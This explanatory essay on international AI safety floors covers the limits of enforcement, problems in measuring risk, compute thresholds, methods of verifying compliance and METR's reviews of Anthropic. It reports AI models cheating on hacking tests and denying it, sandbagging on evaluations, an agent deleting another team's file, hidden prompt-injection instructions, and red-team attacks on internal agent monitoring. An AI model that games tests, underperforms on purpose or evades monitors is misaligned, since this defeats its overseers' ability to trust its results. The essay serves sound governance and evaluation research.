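Nobody can enforce much against a developer once it has published a model's weights. Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours because the model ran on computers the company controlled. If it had published the weights, an order to withdraw the model would have left every downloaded copy working. American export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, which would limit even the home government's power. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that an EU ban may not matter if the model remains on the internet. Article 93 of the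 AI Act lets the Commission request a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall, although Scannell said the AI Office cannot restrict a model's sale.

A company in a country outside the agreement can undermine a floor without relocating, by publishing an open-weight model that people in every participating country can download. Governments have begun to rely on such models. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Lawfare. Regulating local deployers, as Hacker and colleagues advise, would help with hospitals and banks that use open models, but it would not stop a criminal who runs a copy at home.

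### Do companies adopt the strictest rules everywhere?

The more hopeful view is that companies will apply the strictest large market's rules worldwide, because one product is cheaper to make than several. This is called the "Brussels effect", after the EU's habit of setting standards that others follow. For example, after the EU required USB-C charging ports on phones, Apple switched to them globally.

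AI products are easier to vary by country than phones are. Apple would have needed different hardware to keep its old port outside Europe, whereas an AI company can disable a feature for European users in software. The delayed European launches show that companies are willing to do this. Lancieri and colleagues consider a Brussels effect in AI unlikely for the next few years, partly because governments see AI as a matter of national power.

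The argument is weaker for risk assessment. A developer that tests a model for hacking ability before launching it in Europe learns the same thing about the model it sells in Brazil, and it would have to do extra work to give Brazilians a less thoroughly tested one. Tests may therefore spread more readily than the restrictions they lead to, because a developer could discover a danger, add a safeguard in Europe and leave it out elsewhere. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

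The June order had a similar global effect by accident. It restricted foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. A rule is more likely to spread when companies cannot easily distinguish the people it covers from everyone else. But most AI rules apply by country, which companies can usually identify from a customer's address or internet connection.

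The EU's influence on AI is still hard to measure because enforcement is so recent. The Commission's first regulatory step under the AI Act was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world, according to MLex. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

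## Can AI risk be measured well enough for a floor to bind?

A government that can regulate a developer still needs to determine whether the developer's model meets the floor. A floor binds only if two competent assessors, testing the same model separately, would usually agree on whether it passes. Otherwise a developer can choose a more lenient assessor, and a government can adopt a more lenient method, without breaking the rule. The tests available in 2026 can distinguish a model built very carelessly from one built carefully, but they cannot support a single numerical threshold like the 8% minimum for bank capital.

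### What a bank supervisor and an AI assessor measure

| | Bank supervisor | AI assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Possible losses on loans and other assets | What a model can do, and how often it misbehaves |
| Unit | Money | Pass rates on tasks that the tester chose |
| Check against events | Many defaults every year | Few serious incidents so far |
| Source of the limit | The Basel Committee | Mostly the developer |

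Most AI tests measure capabilities. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that a capability is a source of risk rather than the risk itself. To estimate the risk, an assessor also needs a scenario in which the model leads to harm, and estimates of how likely the scenario is and how severe the harm would be.

Suppose ten criminal groups a year each attempt an attack that would cause $500 million of damage if it succeeded. Each attack has a 2% chance of success without an AI model's help and a 6% chance with it. The model adds 10 × 0.04 × $500 million, or $200 million a year, in expected harm. A laboratory test can help estimate only the rise from 2% to 6%. If the number of groups could be anything from one to 100, the same test result is compatible with anything from $20 million to $2 billion a year in added expected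 harm.

Banks' risk figures are also estimates, but borrowers default every year, so researchers could compare the estimates with actual defaults and show that German banks' estimates were too low. Severe AI harms have been too rare for anyone to check AI risk estimates in the same way.

### Why a test gives a lower bound

A tester who sees a model break into a practice network knows it can do at least that, but a failed attempt shows only that the model failed with the tools, instructions and computing time provided. A criminal with better software might get further with the same model. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. For this reason, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate forecasts for agents with basic tools and prompts and for agents with optimised ones.

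A test can also miss an ability by chance. A model that succeeds on 22% of attempts will fail 12 times in a row about 5% of the time, and an attacker can try more than 12 times.

Safety decisions need evidence of an upper bound on what a model can do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releases partly by pointing to such bounds. A benchmark, a standard set of tasks, can supply one only while models still fail it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while the later GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12. A perfect score doesn't show how much more the model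 could do.

### Results that shift with the set-up

Government testers have been working on common methods since November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial described in Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The network later ran a third exercise. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the report published that January, lists nine participants, not including the United States.

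In the part that Singapore led, two models acted as agents on about 160 tasks involving fraud or leaks of private data, in English and eight other languages. The testers had to decide what counted as safe. If a user asked for something criminal, the agent passed only if it refused. If the user's request was harmless but a file contained a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger, the agent had to resist that instruction without refusing the whole task.

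Laboratories could reasonably disagree about how to score refusals. Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 harmless tasks safely, refuses 20 and does something harmful in the other 40. Its pass rate is 40% if refusals count as failures and 60% if they count as safe. A minimum pass rate of 50% would block the agent in a country that uses the first rule and allow it in a country that uses the second.

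Graders can also disagree. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes an exercise that used two AI models as judges alongside human reviewers and recorded how often their verdicts differed. It lists different views of a task and its context as one possible reason.

UK AISI reports that the highest pass rates in any language were about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier exercise, where models only held conversations, pass rates reached about 99%. The comparison is rough because the models, topics and amounts of data also differed, but a developer free to choose its own test would still have good reason to choose a conversational one.

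Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Excluding those passes, the rate was 26.1%. Warnings against cheating cut it sharply overall but increased it in four models. NIST, America's standards agency, had previously found cheating in 0.3% of the records from Cybench, a common hacking benchmark. The two audits counted cheating differently, but assessors whose results differ this much could not enforce the same limit.

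UK AISI found a similar problem in five OpenAI and Anthropic models in July 2026. The models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of hacking runs, according to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026). *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them did not admit it when asked. UK AISI staff check runs by hand before publishing results. Without such checks, a score is not even a lower bound on a model's skill, because a model that looked up the answer may lack the skill being tested.

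### Test recognition and private pass marks

A model may also perform below its ability when tested. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites 2024 research in which advanced models underperformed on evaluations they recognised, a behaviour known as sandbagging. That research showed that models can do this, but not how often they do it in ordinary safety tests. More testing of the same kind would not solve the problem, because repeated runs average out only random errors, and a model that recognises a test could underperform every time.

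Even when a test score is reliable, someone has to set the pass mark, and developers mostly choose their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards. In one kind of test it describes, novices work through a simulated biological attack with and without a model's help. Suppose 10% of them succeed alone and 18% succeed with help. A developer that sets its threshold at a rise of five percentage points must add safeguards, while one that sets it at 15 need not, even though both correctly measured the same eight-point rise. By contrast, banks that lowered their risk weights still had to meet an 8% capital minimum that they had not chosen.

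Outsiders cannot always check the developer's judgement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to internal data when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, to keep it from rival developers. Much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations. A second assessor could not repeat the analysis from what was published.

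### How a compute threshold goes stale

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use training computation to determine which models they cover, with thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations respectively. Two assessors with access to a developer's records should agree on the count. But a developer with better methods can train an equally capable model with less computation.

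On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. Anthropic had called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it backed SB 53. Since June it has recommended a threshold of 10^25, although it expects to be affected more than most other developers.

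backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on tracking computing power. Another user replied that it left room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10^26, which is true, since McCandlish referred only to most models. A law with that threshold may therefore still cover a developer's flagship while missing smaller models that are nearly as capable.

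Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would keep models of that ability covered for about two more years, but it would also cover more harmless models.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to push it below set limits until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific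 problems. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each company also measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The same figure from two developers would therefore mean different things.

### What uniform testing reveals

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which runs the same tests on different developers' models. Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. In one test, agents carry out ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan records how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up shared storage and deleted a file another team was still using.

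| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a floor would have to apply to each model rather than rely on the developer's reputation. The differences between the best models are less certain. With its margin of error, Claude Opus 5.5's result runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so an assessor could not tell whether it met a limit of 5%. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many scenarios.

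The ranking also depends on which danger is being measured. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material that agents read, according to Faisal.

Even for one danger, the result depends on how many times the attacker tries. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons failed on 1.4% of single attempts, and Gemini 4 Neon's on 5.7%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have a 51% chance of getting through Astra's safeguards at least once and a 95% chance with Neon's. Astra would meet a 5% limit on the chance of failure in one attempt but far exceed the same limit over 50.

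Gray Swan runs the tests itself, whereas banks did their own calculations in the Basel Committee's 2013 exercise. This removes the developer's influence over the method, although Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers. There is also some evidence that different testers would agree, which a single tester's consistency cannot show. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, compares what it would cost an attacker to defeat four models' safeguards. An attacker could defeat those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, but those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. The models and methods differed from Gray Swan's, but both testers found OpenAI and Anthropic well ahead of xAI and some of Google's models.

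### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta proposes a counterpart to the capital ratio for models that developers use internally. A riskier model would need larger "buffers", such as more testing, independent audits, or limits on who can use it and on its network access. Three measures would determine the size of the buffers.

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

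ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computation used in training. A is the model's autonomy, from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous system yet seen. R is the model's reach, also from 0 to 1, relative to the most widely deployed model.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, giving less weight to hours from testers who depend on the developer or have limited access. The Alignment Robustness Score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

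Mehta's example is an imaginary research agent with about 400 users inside a company. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. It has broad access to tools and a lasting memory, so its autonomy is 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85. Its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25, because other systems depend on code it writes. The central estimate is

3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

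but Mehta uses the high end of both ranges:

3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10^25

The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10^25, so only the cautious estimate puts the model in it. The developer disclosed only part of what the agent can do, which widens the range for autonomy and puts the developer at a disadvantage.

| Tester | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
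| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. This model has 588 weighted hours and a score of 0.62, so the developer must isolate it from most of the network, stop it from writing to the shared code until an independent audit, add no users or tools, and pay for more outside testing. The developer could raise the total by giving the national institute full access, because the institute's 80 hours would then count as 80 instead of 32. Mehta chose all these weights and limits for illustration.

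The low ends of the two ranges would give an ECAR of only 1.65 × 10^25, so honest assessors could differ almost fourfold. Mehta proposes standard tables that any trained evaluator would apply in the same way. They would serve the same purpose as Basel's output floor, which is 72.5% of the standardized figure, though Mehta does not specify a percentage for AI. If the tables gave this model 4.8 × 10^25 and the developer's own assessment gave 1.5 × 10^25, a 72.5% floor would require the developer to use at least 3.5 × 10^25. The developer would also publish both figures, so outsiders could see the gap, and independent auditors could check the developer's inputs.

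Standard tables would make assessors agree, but would not make their scores accurate. Autonomy and reach are also scored relative to the leading system, so a model's ECAR can fall when a rival improves. If a rival released an agent twice as autonomous, this model's autonomy score would drop from 0.85 to 0.425 and its ECAR to 3.2 × 10^25, taking it out of the strictest tier even though the model had not changed. Unless regulators kept lowering the tier thresholds, the floor would weaken as AI advanced. Mehta also wants requirements to tighten whenever capabilities surge across the industry, which might compensate, but the main trigger is growth in ECAR itself.

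ECAR also has the weakness of compute thresholds. A developer that trained an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation would get a tenth of the score. The example uses the computation figure that the developer disclosed, without the adjustment for better algorithms that the word "effective" suggests.

### Which differences from banking are fatal?

Mehta concedes that the comparison with banks fails in four ways. Auditors have no balance sheet to check a developer's safety against. No market continually reprices the developer's risk. AI capabilities change in weeks or quarters, whereas credit cycles last years. And while a central bank can act as lender of last resort in a panic, nobody can do the equivalent once a dangerous AI system has spread.

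The lack of a market price matters least, because supervisors can calculate a bank's capital ratio without one. But pressure from investors probably helped weak banks rebuild their capital after 1988. An AI floor would have less of that pressure behind it and would depend more on inspectors.

Some kinds of audit are possible even without the balance sheet that a true ratio would need. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record all their computing work in a ledger, and argue that strong auditing could keep errors to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. The ledger would show what a developer uses its computers for, but not how dangerous the result is. Classifying the entries also takes judgement. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary around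 work that improves capabilities too fuzzy for a perfect measure, and would rather overcount such work than undercount it.

AI changes too quickly for governments to set numerical thresholds through negotiations like those at Basel. Basel's new trading rules for banks date from 2016, and the United States still had not adopted them in December 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November of that year. A numerical threshold could remain useful only if a technical body had the power to revise it within months.

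Without a lender of last resort, measurement mistakes have worse consequences, though measurement itself is no harder. A bank found to have too little capital can often raise more, but there is no comparable remedy once a model has done irreversible damage. That is a good reason to test models before internal use and to take the cautious end of a range, as Mehta does.

Mehta also accepts that these ratios and tiers might give false assurance, and proposes pilot exercises to test them. The exercises could show whether developers and governments respond faster to a warning. But they could hardly show that a model with a robustness score of 0.62 is more likely to cause a disaster than one with a score of 0.75, because there are too few disasters to compare. A floor expressed as a probability of catastrophe is therefore unworkable, at least for now.

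### A floor on process or on outcomes?

A floor on process would specify who tests a model, with what access and for how long. Two inspectors could easily agree on whether an outside team had full access for six weeks before staff began to use a model. Such a rule would also go out of date more slowly than one based on a score. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) describes a plan to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, so a demanding process rule is at least feasible.

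A developer could meet a requirement for a thousand hours of testing with poor tests, or complete every required step and then release a model that had failed. METR's experience at Anthropic shows that the evidence may be open to interpretation even when evaluators have good access.

A floor on outcomes would stop any model whose risk was too high. Touzet and colleagues outline one version, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the work and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. For this to work, assessors would have to agree far more than they do today on how likely and how severe the harms are.

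FAR.AI's suggested minimum standard for safeguards falls between the two. It consists entirely of defences that some leading developers already use, so an inspector could check whether they are in place without estimating the chance of a disaster. It would do nothing about dangers that no developer can yet defend against.

For now, a floor can bind on process, on safeguards of this kind and on a few outcomes where failures are obvious. If the limit on Gray Swan's cheating test were 20%, Claude Opus 5.5 would meet it even at the top of its margin of error, while Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would exceed it by 30 points or more. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, at 18.6%, is close enough to the limit that regulators would need a rule for borderline results. If they judged models by the top of the margin, a developer with a borderline result would have a reason to pay for more testing.

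## How could compliance with an AI floor be verified?

Verifying compliance with an AI floor means checking whether a developer did what it reported, such as running the required tests before its staff began to use a model, and whether the state enforces the rule as it promised. These are separate questions because a developer can deceive even an honest government, while some governments may overlook breaches they know about.

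| | Did the developer do what it reported? | Does the state enforce what it promised? |
|---|---|---|
| What to check | Test records, the model, its safeguards and the computing used | Laws, inspections and what happened to models that failed |
| Who could check | The national regulator, or an auditor it trusts | Other states, or an international body |
| What cheating would look like | Leaving a model out of the reports, skipping a test or misstating a result | Passing the law but not inspecting, excusing a favoured company or running a secret government project |

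Reviewers checking a state's compliance could start with its regulator's case files. If 10% of honest assessments end in failure, a regulator that reports no failures in 40 assessments looks suspicious, because that would happen by chance only about 1.5% of the time. Ten assessments without a failure would prove little, because that would happen by chance 35% of the time. Few companies build the most capable models, so reviewers would seldom have enough cases for such a comparison. They would have to read individual files or repeat some of the tests, which the Basel Committee's reviewers do not do for banks.

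### What a complete check would cover

The most detailed account of how one government could check another's AI industry comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. A state that wants to prove its compliance has to establish four claims:

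- Its developers' models and their outputs came from the training and use that the developers declared.
- Those models have the required properties, such as a passing score on a test.
- The declared uses account for all the computing in known data centres.
- Nobody has a large hidden data centre.

A cheater will fake whichever claim is least likely to be caught, so a strong check on one claim cannot make up for a weak check on another. Suppose the checks on four claims catch false ones 90%, 80%, 70% and 20% of the time. Laxity was worth 2 in the two-state game, so the penalty has to be at least 2 ÷ 0.2, or 10. Raising the lowest detection rate from 20% to 40% would halve the necessary penalty to 5, while raising the highest from 90% to 99% would leave it at 10.

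Baker and colleagues therefore want several methods of checking each claim. If three methods each miss half of all breaches and fail independently, together they miss only an eighth. But methods that all rely on the developer's own records could fail together. Harack and colleagues address the same problem in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) and stress that states may refuse an agreement if they cannot tell whether others are complying.

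To check the third claim, an inspector would compare the computation a data centre could have done with what its operator declares. Suppose the data centre can carry out 10^26 useful operations a month. Over six months, the operator declares a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations and customer use of 2 × 10^26. That leaves 10^26 operations unexplained, as much as California's threshold for a frontier model, so the inspector would ask what the chips were doing. But if the accounts are accurate only to within 6%, the error that Dean and Larsen expect from strong auditing, the uncertainty over six months is 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is enough to hide an undeclared model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

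### Methods, from least to most intrusive

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness in 2026 | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | What the developer claims | Whatever the developer omits or does not know | In use | Few |
| Whistleblower protection | Skipped tests, hidden results | Breaches known to a few loyal people | Quick to set up; legal protection is patchy | Limited, if staff report in confidence |
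| Outside auditors | Whether records support the claims | Whatever the company withholds | In use at a few companies, mostly by consent | Training methods, unreleased models |
| Government testing | What a model does in the government's own tests | Models that nobody submits | In use in several countries | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
| Reports by data-centre operators | How much computing each customer used | What the computing was for | Simple, but no international system exists | Customers' identities and plans |
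| Monitoring in or near chips | Whether the chips did the declared work | Hidden chips, and whether a test was any good | Mostly research | Potentially everything the chips process |
| Inspection | Whether sites and equipment match the declarations | Sites the inspectors do not know about | Long used for nuclear sites, untried for an AI treaty | Site layout, hardware, any military work |

Published reports reveal only what a developer knows and chooses to include. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its report that a gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed at the company for eleven months. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but nobody could have learned of it from the company's earlier reports.

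Staff may know more than a company publishes. Suppose each person who knows about a breach independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. If ten people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 40%. If 100 people know, it is over 99%. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a secret training run, which needs a large staff, than a test result that three people altered. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, and prefer narrow, confidential ones in which employees can report a breach without publishing trade secrets. California's SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks. Reporting is much harder for an engineer whose own government is breaking an agreement, because that government also controls the police and the courts.

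Auditors can compare a company's claims with its records and test its safeguards by attacking them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR lists new vulnerabilities from both exercises. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

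A government laboratory can run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's. The EU can compel a developer to give it access to a model, while testing before release in the United States is officially voluntary. Baker and colleagues point out that tests of public products would miss any model that a company or a government uses only in private. Such tests also show how a model behaves but not how its developer trained it. A foreign government would also have to trust the laboratory, and it may not if the laboratory belongs to a rival.

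Data-centre operators know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so they could report when a customer has used enough computing to train a frontier model. However, they might not know whether the customer had trained one. Some leading developers also run their own data centres, so they would be reporting on themselves. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report their most powerful models and computing clusters, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal.

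### Monitoring the chips

Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of technical monitoring. The most revealing would use security features inside the chips to record what each chip does for later confidential analysis. Some of these features are already common because they protect against hackers. But a government would have to rely on chips designed by a foreign company, and owners might have to replace chips that were not secure enough.

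Another option is a device that reads the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work. Both sides could inspect the device beforehand, and engineers could add some versions to existing data centres. The remaining option uses sensors such as power meters to estimate how much computing was done. Separate, trusted computers would then repeat small parts of the declared work and check that the results matched.

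The technical methods were not ready in July 2025, when Baker and colleagues judged that a determined state could probably get round them until researchers had made substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but those answers still had to be turned into devices that could survive a serious attack. No international agreement yet requires such equipment, so nobody has tested it against a government with a strong reason to cheat.

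Inspectors would still have to visit, if only to install the devices and check for tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, offers a precedent. It checks whether states comply and leaves any punishment to other governments, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council. A state that refuses to cooperate looks as if it has something to hide. An AI agreement could treat refusal as a breach in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove that the state had broken any other rule.

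### Why a training run is easier to confirm than a risk assessment

A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for months, draws a great deal of power and involves many staff. It also produces a model that inspectors can compare with the training records. A risk assessment leaves far less evidence. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and tests it with 3 × 10^23, a thousandth as many. Inspectors whose computing accounts had a 1% error could detect the training run, but they could not tell from those accounts whether the tests had taken place.

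Good records would show an inspector which model the developer tested and what score it got, but the inspector would still have to judge whether the tests suited the danger and whether the scores justified the conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 report failed at that stage. It relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR (2026) thought the survey gave little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and the way it divided up the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked a way AI could greatly speed up research. An inspector who confirmed only that the survey had taken place would have missed these weaknesses.

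Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that much of the talk about auditing is premature because companies don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a published test of its behaviour simply because its developer trained it to do well on such tests.

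This objection applies more strongly to a floor on outcomes than to one on process, because an inspector can check a process without resolving the scientific questions about loss of control. But Baker and colleagues concede that even perfect verification of a technical rule would not show whether the rule addresses the danger that prompted it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in 2025. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts. It acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it let the review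 appear without redactions.

METR went much further when it studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed roughly fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data. The data included scores for unreleased models, training measurements and forecasts for a future model, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

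Anthropic's safety policy contains a warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration in AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capability progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and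 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

An auditor who checked the public sentence against the central estimate of 1.97 would have passed it, because that figure is less than two. The public version left out Anthropic's doubt, which METR could see only because it had the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold.

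METR published a second assessment the same day, 5 November, of the position in October. Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A limit of two falls inside all these ranges, so even evaluators with inside access could not say for certain whether the company had passed it. Anthropic had told investors that week that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models.

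### Access, independence and publication

METR got more access than it had expected, but Anthropic could decline any request. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between improving capabilities and researching safety. METR disclosed this but could do nothing more. Under a rule like the IAEA's, the withdrawal might have counted against the company.

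Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Some METR employees also have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of those companies' staff. One member of the review team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work.

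METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews, although developers give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Donations fund it, and it had recently raised commitments of about $71 million. It also published an unwelcome finding just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Gyges therefore goes too far in dismissing METR as a check. But METR warned that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised the redactions, a worry that a bank supervisor with legal powers does not have.

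Anthropic alone decided what to redact. METR could say where the redactions affected its conclusions, and it listed what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some evidence could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other laboratories go faster. This is a serious reason if the danger is that AI research is moving too quickly, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which competes with those laboratories.

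A government body or a second evaluator could read the full version without publishing it, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand it. Anthropic gave six METR employees desks and company equipment in October. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

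The review was also slow. METR published its verdict on the July models 16 weeks after the date it was assessing, and by then Anthropic had built newer ones. If a floor applied before internal use, reviewers would need to reach a verdict within days or weeks.

### Verification between rivals

A Chinese official who read METR's assessment would have had to trust an American non-profit's reading of evidence that an American company had removed. An American official would have the same problem with a Chinese review on the same terms. States that distrust each other need evidence they can check for themselves, but that evidence often contains the secrets they most want to protect. A rival with a model's weights could run the model, and training records could help the rival catch up.

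Baker and colleagues reply that computers can be used to check secret information without revealing it. Suppose the United States and China agreed on a test and inspected a computer together. An American developer could load its model onto that computer, and only the score would leave the room. China would learn whether the model had passed without getting the model. A score on a hacking test would still show a rival how good the model is at hacking, but reporting only a pass or a fail would reveal less.

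Anyone who holds secrets becomes a target. Attackers stole a key to METR's account for public AI models in March 2026, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An international inspectorate with information from every leading developer would attract much more capable attackers. The inspectorate would be safer if it never held model weights and examined them only on the developer's premises.

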